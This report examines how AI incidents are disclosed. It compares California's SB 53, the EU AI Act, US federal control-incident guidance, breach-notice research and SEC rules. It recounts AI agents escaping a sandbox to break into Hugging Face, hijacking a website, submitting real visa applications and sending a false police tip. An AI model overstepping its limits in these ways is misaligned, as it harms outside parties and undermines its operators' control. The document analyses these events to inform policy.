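California has obtained information by other means. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and then subpoenaed OpenAI for more details about the security of its models, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. In November he sued, claiming that OpenAI's lack of safeguards led to the hack, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026).

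### The European Union's rules

OpenAI notified EU authorities about the breach, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from GovAI, an AI governance think tank. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission.

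Under the Act, a serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Harm to one person can be enough, whereas California's definition of catastrophic risk sets its threshold for people harmed at more than 50.

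The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary code that developers can use to show they are complying with the Act, adds deadlines. They run from the day a developer learns that its model was involved:

| Type of incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack | 5 days |
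| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The developer must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. The code also calls for an account of the chain of events and a root cause analysis, so the AI Office should learn much more than California would from a minimal report.

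OpenAI has signed the code, and the five-day deadline appears to apply to the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI sent a notification, but the Act may not have required one, since companies sometimes notify authorities as a precaution.

GovAI points out that the EU system does not require an independent investigation, or require developers to share what they learn with the rest of the industry. Reporting to the AI Office also does not oblige a developer to publish anything.

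### The federal steps of October 2026

The White House became involved after Anthropic disclosed several more incidents. In one, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used that. It submitted 20 incomplete applications between May and August, and the department processed none of them, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026).

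A new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI), responded that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Days later it put Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, in charge of designing a process for reporting incidents to federal officials. The task force's demand is not a statute, and until the process exists, developers have little guidance on which incidents count or what "immediately" means.

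An instruction to report immediately may achieve little if the developer is slow to detect incidents, as another of Anthropic's cases shows. In July one of its models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic did not detect this until late September, and told the police in early October. The police complained of a delay of roughly two months, but nearly all of that time had passed before Anthropic detected the tip. Better monitoring could have shortened the delay by weeks, compared with a few days for faster reporting.

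The day after Michael's appointment, three federal agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published voluntary guidance. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) introduces the term "control incident" for an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and so compromises the limits or oversight its operator imposed. An event can qualify even if it affects no outsider. If an attacker tricks the model into misbehaving, the agencies treat the attacker's instructions as the primary cause, so the misbehavior does not by itself make the event a control incident.

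The Hugging Face breach easily fits this definition because no one had told the agents to leave the sandbox or attack the company. The agencies' definition doesn't require anyone to decide whether the agents were deceptive or whether the event made a catastrophe more likely, which are the questions that make California's test so difficult.

The agencies also define a near miss as an event that created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident but did not become one. This definition is narrower than one based on harm. An agent that escapes its sandbox but does no damage has caused a control incident under the federal guidance, though many people would call it a near miss.

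Of the ten recommended practices, the last three are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. The guidance is unusual in treating public disclosure as a normal part of incident response. According to Hoefer, it also calls for tamper-resistant logs and an analysis of root causes, which would give a developer reliable information to disclose. But developers don't have to follow any of it. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin, still listed sharing incident information as an area for future work.

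California law could give the guidance more force. SB 53 allows the Office of Emergency Services to designate a federal law or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as the state's own. A developer could then choose to follow the federal standard instead, and failing to meet it would violate state law.

### How little reaches the public

SB 53 exempts critical safety incident reports from California's public records law, so the public cannot use that law to obtain them. It also exempts reports from whistleblowers and large developers' summaries of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, which they must send the state, normally every three months. Officials may share incident reports with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. Before doing so, they must "strongly consider" trade secrets and security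 risks, according to the text of the reporting section reproduced by CounselStack.

Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents confidentially, through a portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Cal OES, which runs the portal, must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public.

The main product of this reporting will be a yearly summary for the Legislature and the governor, which the office must anonymise and aggregate. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. An earlier version of the bill would instead have directed the attorney general to publish a yearly summary, according to a California State Assembly analysis of that version.

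Even if the summary becomes public, a low number would mean only that the office had reviewed few reports that met a narrow definition, not that little had gone wrong. Officials placed the Hugging Face breach, the best-known AI incident of 2026, below the threshold, so the first summary could leave it out and still be accurate.

No other source can supply the missing total of incidents. KQED warned in July that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta and others did not mean that they had no incidents to report. By September, Mission Local had reported that Meta had disclosed one. Reuters had also linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which OpenAI had not disclosed. GovAI observes that the public learned about the recent incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, the companies they had breached and government testers, and it does not list mandatory reporting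 among these sources.

### Should reports be confidential or public?

Aviation offers good evidence for keeping reports confidential. Since 1976, NASA has collected reports of mistakes and near misses from American pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers. It removes identifying details, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for people who promptly report their own unintentional violations. A pilot who nearly lands on the wrong runway can report it without risking their career. If reports led to public blame, the pilot might sensibly say nothing, and nobody would learn that the runway markings were confusing.

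AI developers have similar reasons to keep quiet. Hoefer points out that a candid report may describe what failed and what engineers knew at the time, which is what a plaintiff or prosecutor wants to know. In its August report, OpenAI admitted that staff had missed earlier signs, and less than three months later California sued the company over its safeguards. Even if the report did not contribute to the lawsuit, lawyers at other developers have reason to recommend shorter reports.

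Arnold and Llerena warn that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that don't. Readers who judge developers by how many incidents they have announced will therefore tend to think worst of the most open ones.

But aviation provides much less support for California's kind of confidentiality. NASA conceals who made each report but publishes many of the reports in a searchable public database. After a serious accident, a separate public agency investigates and publishes its findings, which name the airline. California's law keeps both the contents of each report and the developer's name from the public.

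Anonymity would also be harder to achieve in AI than in aviation, because only a handful of companies train frontier models, whereas thousands of pilots could have made a given mistake. In July 2026, for example, readers would have known which company filed an anonymous report of several hundred agents breaking into a website that hosts AI models.

Public scrutiny that summer had clear benefits that a confidential report to an office in Sacramento probably would not have had. Arnold and Llerena describe outside experts as "invaluable" in analysing the Hugging Face breach, and note that many of the best questions came from academics, sceptics and people working at OpenAI and its competitors. Ryan Greenblatt publicly questioned OpenAI's first statement and later helped lead the outside investigation. OpenAI's disclosure also prompted Anthropic to search its own records.

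Public discussion also produced the marketing-stunt theory and headlines about a rogue machine. But gaps in OpenAI's statement encouraged those mistakes, so the mistakes are a reason to publish better information and only weak evidence that OpenAI should have published less.

Healey (2026), in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, argues that rules for reporting cyber incidents should follow from their public purposes. Applied to AI, his approach suggests using both confidential and public reports. An authority that may need to stop an attack needs a fast, confidential report, even if it is incomplete. Reports of near misses inside a company can also be confidential, provided that somebody publishes the lessons. The case for a public report is much stronger when an incident has affected people outside the company, because the victims already know part of the story and others may need to protect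 themselves.

### Proposals for reform

Most reformers want a broader definition of a reportable incident. Arnold and Llerena would base the decision to report on whether an event is likely to change what the government or the public understands about the risks. Unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in a dangerous field and failures of safety or security could all qualify. Deception or loss of control would be enough to require a report, but neither would be necessary. They would also let regulators revise the categories, since some events will become less informative once they are well understood.

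GovAI would extend reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. Reports under SB 53 must already state whether an incident involved internal use, so an unreleased model can cause a reportable incident. But the incident must still meet the law's definition, which usually means that somebody has been hurt.

A broader definition would bring more reports, and the two proposals handle that burden differently. Arnold and Llerena would keep the first notice simple, require details later, and let developers report many of the less urgent events in regular batches. They would also give authorities the power to investigate when the first report leaves important questions open. GovAI would specify which data developers must preserve and require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. It would also test "safe harbor" arrangements,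 which protect companies that report early and candidly. These would address the fear of lawsuits, but without careful limits they could also shelter a company that had been careless.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, is more favourable to the existing law. It calls SB 53 a "critical first step" that trusts companies to manage risks and gives government the means to check their claims. But it concludes that California will need to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

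OpenAI wants a stronger law too, although it lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. In August 2026 it asked California to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the cost could create a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller competitors. Kimura also thought the protections might be necessary. The Philadelphia case supports him, because a reporting deadline doesn't help if the developer hasn't noticed the incident.

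These proposals would mostly inform governments and other developers. Arnold and Llerena's proposal would do the most to inform the public, because it would allow the government to publish information from reports where appropriate. A law could go further and require the authority to publish a version of each serious report with sensitive details removed, much as NASA does for aviation. Readers would then have an account of the incident even if the developer was unwilling to publish one.

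## What do data breach notices show about wording that people understand?

A data breach notice tells people that someone has, or may have, obtained their personal information. American companies have had to send these notices since the first such law took effect in California in 2003. Researchers have since analysed the letters, surveyed recipients and measured changes in identity theft, so there is far more evidence about breach notices than about AI incident disclosures.

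### How breach notification works

California's AI law relies on confidential reports to the state, but its data breach law makes companies write to the people affected. Joe Simitian, one of the legislators behind the breach law, said it was meant to let people at risk know to protect themselves and to give companies a reason to improve their security (quoted in Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, 2011). Every US state now has a similar law.

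The California Legislature (2015) later added a required title, "Notice of Data Breach", and five fixed headings. They cover the event itself, the kinds of data exposed, the company's response, the steps open to the recipient and where to learn more. The statute, as CounselStack reproduces it, also requires plain language and type of at least 10 points. No heading covers how serious the breach is, so a company can follow the format without making that clear to the reader.

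California law set no fixed number of days for notifying residents of a breach until January 2026. Companies now have 30 calendar days from discovering or hearing of the breach, as the law firm Pillsbury explains in *California data breach notification requirements*. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, a company may wait longer if law enforcement needs it to, or while it determines the scope of the breach and restores its systems. The exception for determining scope could weaken the deadline considerably, because a company may need weeks to work out whose data it lost. If a breach affects more than 500 residents, the company must also send a copy of its letter to the attorney general. California is one of several states that publish these copies, so researchers can study them.

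*You 'Might' Be Affected* (Zou, Danino and colleagues, 2019) explains that under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company must notify the data protection authority of a breach within 72 hours. It has to tell the people whose data it lost only if the breach is likely to put them at high risk, and then "without undue delay".

The US health privacy law, HIPAA, gives hospitals and insurers up to 60 days to write to patients about a breach. The federal health department also publishes a list of breaches that affected 500 people or more, with the name of each organisation and the number of people affected. Anyone can use the list to count large health breaches, which is not yet possible for AI incidents.

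### What companies wrote

Zou and colleagues scored 161 notices from the first half of 2018, drawn from Maryland's public database, with the Flesch Reading Ease formula, which gives higher scores to text with shorter words and sentences. Of these notices, 97% scored as "difficult" or "fairly difficult". The median notice required a tenth-grade reading level (about age 15), above the seventh to ninth grade that experts recommend for the general public. The median length was 1,575 words, or about six minutes of reading.

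Reading formulas don't measure vagueness. "You may be affected" scores about 76 out of 100 on the Flesch scale, which is fairly easy, but the reader still doesn't know whether anyone has their data. Zou and colleagues found such hedges in 70% of the notices. Only 14% stated plainly that the breach had exposed the recipient's information.

Another 40% told readers that the company had no evidence of anyone misusing the data. This is often true but rarely informative, because a company usually can't see what thieves do with stolen data, and thieves may wait months before using it. Zou and colleagues worry that readers will take "no evidence" to mean "no risk". They don't accuse every company that hedges of trying to mislead, and they accept that some companies don't know who is affected.

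The notices gave plenty of advice, but it was hard to use. The median notice recommended eight actions, and one recommended 16. One of the most effective actions is a credit freeze, which stops lenders from seeing a person's credit report and so makes it hard for a thief to borrow in that person's name. But 73% of the notices mentioned a freeze only in an appendix, usually as one option among many.

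California's headings appeared in 62% of these notices, although Maryland didn't require them. A standard format evidently spreads easily, even where it isn't compulsory. But the text under the headings was still hard to read, and California's law does not define "plain language". Maryland required companies to list the types of information involved, and 94% did. Only 64% of the notices gave the date of the breach, which Maryland did not require. Without that date, readers can't tell how long a thief has had their details.

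### What recipients understood

Zou and colleagues studied the text of the notices and did not test readers, but they cite earlier interviews about the 2017 breach at Equifax, a credit reporting company. People in those interviews complained that "may have been impacted" left them wondering whether they were affected. Zou and colleagues also cite an experiment with notices about stolen passwords. Most of those notices worried people without making them intend to change their passwords.

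*Consumer Attitudes Toward Data Breach Notifications and Loss of Personal Information* (Ablon, Heaton and colleagues, 2016), a study for the research organisation RAND, is the largest survey of recipients cited here. It covered 2,038 American adults in 2015, 998 of whom had received a breach notice at some point. Asked about their latest notice, 18% of recipients said the company had never told them what kind of information was involved. Yet nearly all the notices in Maryland's database three years later contained that information. Notices may have improved in the meantime, but some of these recipients had probably overlooked the relevant line or forgotten it.

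About half of the recipients had changed a password or PIN, and 22% had done nothing. Of those offered free credit monitoring or similar help, 62% remembered accepting it. An official at Experian, which sells such services, put the usual acceptance rate below 10%, so people may remember being more careful than they were. Ablon and colleagues also found that 77% were highly satisfied with the company's response. People can be satisfied with a letter they have misunderstood, so this figure doesn't prove that the letters were good.

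In *Now I'm a bit angry*, Mayer, Zou and colleagues (2021) avoided some of the problems of memory by showing people real breaches that had exposed their own data. They recruited 413 people online and checked their email addresses against Have I Been Pwned, a public database of breaches, which listed at least one breach for 302 of them. They showed each of these people up to three breaches and asked what they knew and had done about each one. In 74% of cases the person had not known about the breach.

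Before showing people the details of a breach, Mayer and colleagues asked them why they thought it had exposed their email address. Only 14% blamed the hackers or the company that lost the data. About half pointed to their own use of email, such as signing up to many websites with one address. They were partly right, because the same study found that older and more heavily used addresses were more likely to appear in breaches. But the thirteen people who mentioned their passwords were mistaken. A weak password can make a breach worse for its owner, but it doesn't cause a company to lose its database.

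When people don't have an explanation, many supply one from what they already believe. In the study by Mayer and colleagues, they mostly blamed themselves. Readers of the invented Corvane notice similarly filled its gaps with their views of AI companies. Mayer and colleagues did not test any company's letter, though, so their study doesn't show how much a clearer letter would have helped.

### Rewriting a hedged sentence

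In the Corvane example, the company's model copied a small retailer's customer list during a test, and Corvane told the retailer four days later. Suppose that the list contained names, email addresses and recent orders. A typical letter from the retailer to its customers might begin:

> We are writing to inform you of a security incident that may have involved some of your personal information, although at this time we have no evidence of misuse.

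A clearer version would be:

> On 3 March, an AI model that the company Corvane was testing copied our customer list, including your name, email address and recent orders. Corvane told us on 7 March that it had deleted its copy. We have not been able to check this. Someone with these details could send you a convincing message about an order, so please don't click on links in such messages. Go to our website instead.

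The most important change is from "may have involved" to "copied". The retailer knows that its whole list was on the model's side of the connection, so it has no reason to hedge. Zou and colleagues cite research in which clear evidence of being affected encouraged people to sign up for fraud protection. If the retailer knew just that the model had copied part of the list, it should hedge only about whose details were copied: "The model copied about half of our customer list. We can't tell whether your details were in that half."

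The revised notice replaces "security incident" with an account of who did what, so customers have no reason to suspect that their own password was the cause. It also lists the copied items instead of saying "some of your personal information," which warns customers about fake order messages and reassures them that the model did not copy their card numbers. The dates show how long their details were exposed before the retailer knew.

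The sentence about misuse needed the most work because "We have no evidence" can mean that the retailer searched thoroughly, searched badly or never looked. In the new version, the retailer reports what Corvane told it and admits that nobody has confirmed this, so customers can decide how much weight to give the claim. The retailer then ties its advice to a specific danger, which makes it easier to see why the advice matters. It also gives only one piece of advice, so customers don't have to choose among eight.

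The rewrite is more than twice as long as the original, but the extra words are worth including. The rewrite is based mainly on reasoning and on studies of separate features, because none of the studies above compared two complete letters. Testing single sentences may not show which version people understand better. When Shen (2022) piloted a survey about isolated sentences from breach notices with 22 people, many mostly commented on the missing background. A better test would give each version to a different group and ask readers what happened, whether they were affected and what they should do.

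### Do the notices reduce harm?

Because states passed their breach disclosure laws at different times, Romanosky and colleagues could compare identity theft reports made to the Federal Trade Commission before and after each law. They used reports from 2002 to 2009 and accounted for lasting differences between states and for national trends. In the published version, they reported that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average.

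The effect is modest but useful, though the letters themselves may have contributed little to it. People who received a letter may have protected their accounts, or companies may have improved their security to avoid sending one. The study measured the combined result and could not separate the two.

Kesari (2022), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, examined the laws' provisions separately, using data going back to 2000. Requiring companies to notify only consumers had a small effect. Requiring them to notify state regulators as well reduced reports of identity theft by about 10%. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from pressure on companies, which does not depend on whether consumers understand the notices they receive.

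Customers seem to exert less of that pressure than legislators hoped. In RAND's survey, only 11% of recipients had stopped dealing with the company. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, studied actual purchases after the hardware chain Home Depot lost 56 million card numbers in 2014. They expected angry customers to leave where they had an easy alternative, so they compared 188 stores within three miles of a Lowe's, Home Depot's main rival, with 114 that were farther away. They found no sign in 20 weeks of debit card payments that customers had left.

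The estimate for sales is imprecise and does not rule out a fall of around 15% at the stores near a rival. The estimate for visits is more precise, and makes a fall of more than about 5% unlikely. The comparison would also miss any loss of customers that was equal across all the stores. Even so, this evidence gives little support for expecting a clear notice to drive customers away.

*Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* reports no systematic fall in the number or size of breaches after states passed these laws. But Romanosky and colleagues point out that many breaches enter the statistics only once a law forces companies to disclose them, which could hide a real improvement.

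### Notice fatigue

People who receive many warnings may start to ignore them, especially if nothing bad follows. Critics of breach laws warned about this **notice fatigue** when most of the laws were new. Companies and legislators could use it to justify sending or requiring fewer notices, so it matters how strong the evidence for it is.

About half of the people in RAND's survey who had received a breach notice in the previous year had received at least two. Ablon and colleagues suspected that the true number was higher, because people who have stopped paying attention to notices won't remember them. Although 22% of recipients did nothing, this is weak evidence of fatigue because some had nothing useful to do. One said they could not change their health insurance, and another said the hacked account held nothing of financial importance.

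Mayer and colleagues asked people how they felt about each breach, and only 5% of the answers expressed fatigue. Another 23% expressed a lack of concern, often because people thought the data was unimportant or barely remembered the company. People who are unconcerned for these reasons may have judged the risk correctly, and would not necessarily ignore a notice about their bank.

Kesari's results include the most suggestive evidence that trivial notices teach people to ignore serious ones. Laws that did not exclude low-risk breaches increased reports of identity theft by 4%, as one would expect if people were ignoring serious notices. But the increase was in reports, and people who receive more notices may check their accounts more often and report thefts they would otherwise have missed. The studies also did not follow the same people as they received more notices, which would be the most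 direct way to detect fatigue.

Researchers disagree about what companies should tell consumers. Mayer and colleagues want companies to tell people about every breach and would drop the GDPR's high-risk test, since people can't act on a breach they haven't heard of. Zou and colleagues recommend that companies overstate an uncertain risk rather than understate it, although they recognise that this could make readers less attentive later. Kesari's findings favour sending consumers letters about only some breaches, while reporting more of them to regulators. That seems the better approach on present evidence, because a regulator can notice a pattern in small breaches that would mean little to any one recipient.

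### What carries over to AI incidents

A breach notice goes to a known recipient who can usually take some protective step, while most public disclosures of AI incidents have no known recipient and no such step to recommend. When an AI incident exposes someone's data or accounts, the lessons from breach notices apply almost directly. Hugging Face's first statement, for example, advised its users to replace their access keys. The law may not always require a letter, because breach laws mostly cover information like Social Security numbers, card numbers and medical records. They would often not cover a list of names and past orders, so the retailer's customers might learn of the exposure only if Corvane or the retailer chose to tell them.

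Most people who read OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face didn't need to do anything. A company can tell readers this in its disclosure and name the exceptions: "You don't need to take any action unless you keep access keys or private data on Hugging Face." Without such a sentence, anxious readers may look for precautions that don't exist, and Hugging Face customers may overlook a step they need to take.

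The advice to overstate uncertain risks in breach notices does not apply to AI incident disclosures. Overstatement makes some sense for breaches because the recommended steps, such as freezing credit or changing a password, are mostly free and worth taking anyway, so a person who worries too much loses an hour. An exaggerated account of an AI incident gives readers no protection and leaves them with a false belief about what AI systems do. An AI disclosure should therefore neither overstate nor understate the risk.

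The criticism of "no evidence" applies more strongly to AI developers, who often hold the records of what their models did. A retailer can't track a stolen list online, but a developer can usually describe how it searched its own records. Anthropic told readers far more by giving the number of affected runs and the total it had reviewed than it would have by saying "we have no evidence of a wider problem". Developers should also state what they could not determine from their records, such as what happened on another company's servers.

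The cause of an AI incident is harder to explain than the cause of a data breach. Most people have a rough idea of what a hacker is and why one would steal card numbers, but their ideas of what an AI agent is vary widely. Even a plain active sentence can mislead them, so it needs to include both what the model did and what people did. "The model reached a retailer's system" leaves out that a technician had left a connection open, while "a technician left a connection open" leaves out that the model used it without being told to.

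Researchers can judge a breach notice partly by counting the people who freeze their credit or change their passwords. Most readers of an AI incident disclosure have no such step to take, so the developer can find out whether they understood it only by asking them questions about it, ideally before publication.

If developers publish every minor event, fatigue could become a problem for AI incident disclosures too, since few people would read even a hundred separate announcements. The breach rules offer a workable division: developers could report most incidents to an authority and tell individuals directly about those that affect them. A public list, like the one for health breaches, would let anyone see how common incidents are without following each one.

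## What do securities rules show about partial and misleading statements?

A company with shares on an American stock exchange must also tell its investors about certain events that affect the value of their shares, and it must not mislead them, even with statements that are literally true. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that enforces these duties, has brought cases over wording as slight as "could" and "a limited number". These cases are a good source on how a company can describe its own security failures accurately and still mislead people.

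These duties now apply to at least one leading AI developer. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026), after a share sale that raised a record $81.3 billion, the figure given in CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Law firms were working on OpenAI's offering documents by September, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?*

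### What counts as material

Most duties to investors depend on **materiality**. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important, a test the Supreme Court set in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976). The Court also asked whether the fact would significantly change the "total mix" of information available. For uncertain events, the Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that companies must weigh how likely the event is against how large its effect would be. A one-in-ten chance of losing half the company's value is probably material, but the certain loss of a few laptops probably isn't.

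No fixed dollar amount makes an event material. The SEC expects companies to consider damage to their reputation, customer relationships and legal position as well as the immediate cost.

### The 2023 rule on cyberattacks

In July 2023 the SEC adopted a rule on when listed companies must report cyberattacks. As adopted, it works in five steps:

1. **Discovery.** The company learns of an incident. This does not start the filing deadline.
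2. **Decision.** The company must decide whether the incident is material "without unreasonable delay". Putting off a board committee's meeting to gain time would count as unreasonable.
3. **Filing.** If the incident is material, the company has four business days from that decision to describe its nature, scope, timing and likely impact. It does so under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form for important news between regular reports. It may leave out technical details that would hinder its response.
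4. **Amendment.** If the company doesn't yet know some of the required facts, it must say so, and add them within four business days of learning them.
5. **Delay for national security.** The attorney general can postpone publication by 30 days if it would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. Extensions can bring the total to 120 days, and the SEC can allow more.

California's AI law gives companies 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, while the SEC gives them four days after they decide the incident is material. The SEC's deadline is therefore looser than it sounds, though it does stop a company that has made that decision from delaying disclosure until a busy news day.

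AT&T used the national security delay in 2024. It learned in April that hackers had copied call and text records covering nearly all its wireless customers, and the Justice Department approved delays in May and June. AT&T told the public on 12 July.

In May 2025 five banking associations petitioned the SEC to remove Item 1.05, arguing that early publication hampers a company's response and gives criminals leverage. They could point to a case from November 2023, when a ransomware gang complained to the SEC that its own victim, the software company MeridianLink, had failed to report the gang's attack, although the deadline had not yet taken effect. In January 2026 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, opened a review of the wider regulation that contains Item 1.05's definitions, aiming to cut immaterial information from company filings.

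### Filing before deciding

After the deadline took effect in December 2023, several companies filed under Item 1.05 before they had decided whether their incidents were material. Microsoft did so in January 2024, after Russian state hackers read the emails of some of its senior executives. It wrote that the attack had not materially affected its operations and that it had not yet determined whether the attack was likely to affect its finances.

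Filing early was a sensible precaution for the company, because the SEC might later call a slow decision unreasonable but was unlikely to punish a company for reporting too soon. However, early filings could mislead readers. Item 1.05 is headed "Material Cybersecurity Incidents", so an investor who saw a filing there could reasonably conclude that the company considered the incident material, even if the text said otherwise.

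In May 2024 Erik Gerding, who directed the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance, asked companies to keep Item 1.05 for incidents they had found to be material. They could report other incidents under Item 8.01, headed "Other Events". If a company later decided that one of those incidents was material, it would file again under Item 1.05 within four business days of deciding. Gerding worried that investors would mistake immaterial incidents for material ones, and the reverse. He stressed that he did not want to discourage voluntary reports, and many companies have since used Item 8.01 for them.

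The guidance changed the heading but not the facts in any filing, because readers had good reason to treat the heading as a statement about severity. AI developers could easily borrow the idea by opening a disclosure with "We have not yet decided how serious this incident was" or "We have judged this incident to be minor, for the reasons below". In its first statement about Hugging Face, OpenAI called the breach "unprecedented", which left readers to guess whether the word referred to the damage, the technique or both.

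### How an accurate statement can mislead

A **half-truth** is a statement that is literally accurate but misleads because of what it leaves out. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not break the main rule against misleading investors, but a half-truth can. The Court compared a child who doesn't tell his parents he ate a whole cake with one who tells them he had dessert. Where no other rule requires disclosure, a company may therefore be safer saying nothing than telling part of the story, which could discourage companies from volunteering information.

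The clearest examples involving cyberattacks come from four settlements that the SEC announced in October 2024. In 2020, hackers linked to Russia hid malicious code in updates to Orion, a network management program made by SolarWinds. The SEC accused four technology companies affected by the same campaign of misleading their investors about it. All four settled without admitting or denying the findings.

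| Company | What it told investors | What it knew, according to the SEC | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unisys | Cyberattacks were a hypothetical risk | Two intrusions had already taken gigabytes of data | $4 million |
| Avaya | An intruder had accessed a "limited number" of its emails | The intruder had also accessed at least 145 files in its cloud storage | $1 million |
| Check Point | It faced intrusions, described in generic terms | It had suffered this particular intrusion | $995,000 |
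| Mimecast | An intruder had taken some source code and accessed some credentials | What kind of code was taken, and how many encrypted credentials the intruder accessed | $990,000 |

Unisys's warning was true in a narrow sense, because a company that has suffered an attack could suffer another. But people don't normally warn that something could happen when it already has, so a reader would conclude that no attack had occurred. Avaya's statement about its emails was also accurate, but it misled readers because they would assume that a company's list of what an intruder accessed included everything important.

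Suppose Corvane, the invented developer whose model copied a retailer's customer list, were a listed company. If Corvane warned in its next annual report that "our models could gain access to other companies' data", it would repeat Unisys's mistake. If it reported that a model had reached "a limited amount of outside data", its mistake would be closer to Avaya's, since the model copied the whole list. A better sentence would be: "In March, one of our models copied a retailer's entire customer list during a test, and similar events could happen again."

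Courts have not settled when a company that warns something might happen must also disclose that it already has. In 2023 a federal appeals court allowed shareholders to sue Facebook over its warnings that outsiders might misuse people's data, because the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already done so. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal, then dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the question.

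### The SolarWinds case

The SEC also sued SolarWinds itself and its head of security, Timothy Brown, in October 2023. Part of the case concerned the company's first filing about the attack, made in December 2020, two days after it learned of the malicious code. SolarWinds wrote that the code "could potentially allow" an attacker to compromise customers' servers. The SEC argued that this was another false hypothetical, because the company already knew of suspicious activity at some customers.

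Judge Paul Engelmayer disagreed and dismissed most of the case in July 2024. He read the filing as a whole and found that it conveyed how serious the attack was. SolarWinds had disclosed, for example, that as many as 18,000 customers might have installed the code, and its shares fell more than 16% that day. In his view, the SEC was using hindsight to criticise a document the company wrote early in its investigation.

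The word "could" therefore hurt Unisys but not SolarWinds, largely because of the surrounding text. SolarWinds' investors knew that a major attack had happened and were unsure only about its reach, while Unisys's investors had no way of knowing about either intrusion.

Engelmayer did let one claim go forward, over the "Security Statement" on SolarWinds's website. The statement described strong controls over passwords and access while the company's staff were discussing serious weaknesses. It was written for customers, but investors could read it too, so it could support a claim of securities fraud. Publicly traded AI developers should expect their safety pages and incident posts to face the same scrutiny.

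The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025 and cannot bring it again. It said the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases. No court decided whether the Security Statement was fraudulent.

### Does enforcement punish victims?

Two of the SEC's five commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, dissented from the October 2024 settlements. They argued that the agency was second-guessing companies in hindsight and faulting them for leaving out details that investors did not need. They also thought companies should be treated as crime victims. They predicted that companies would protect themselves by filling their risk warnings with immaterial events, which would make the important events harder to find.

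This objection is fairly strong for Mimecast, which had told investors that the intruder took code and credentials. Reasonable people can differ on how much more investors needed to know. The objection is much weaker for Unisys, which could have corrected the false impression in one sentence. The prediction about padding is plausible in either case, because a lawyer who fears a lawsuit over an omission will rarely advise a company to write less.

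The argument about victims does not apply well to AI. A foreign intelligence service had attacked Unisys, but when a developer's model breaks into another company, that company is the victim, whether the developer was careless or unlucky.

### What companies leave out

*Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) looked for evidence that companies hide their worst attacks. It compared attacks that companies disclosed with attacks that they withheld and outsiders later discovered. In the month an attack came to light, share values fell by about 0.7% for the disclosed attacks and about 3.6% for the withheld ones.

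Amir and colleagues concluded that managers tend to disclose the milder attacks and withhold the more severe ones. They estimated from share price movements that managers disclose an attack once investors think there is about a 40% chance that one has happened. Some of the larger fall in share price after withheld attacks may instead be a penalty for concealment, since investors who catch a company hiding one problem will wonder about others. The two explanations are hard to separate, but both suggest that silence is poor evidence that nothing serious happened. The study predates the 2023 rule and could not include attacks that nobody discovered.

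The rule seems to have made reports faster but not very informative. The law firm Paul Hastings reviewed 75 filings by 48 companies in roughly the first year and found that 78% came within eight days of discovery. Fewer than 10% described the incident's material impact, and 42% of the companies filed more than once. Some companies had nothing material to describe, and others filed before they knew the impact, but an investor who wanted to know how bad an attack was would usually have had to wait.

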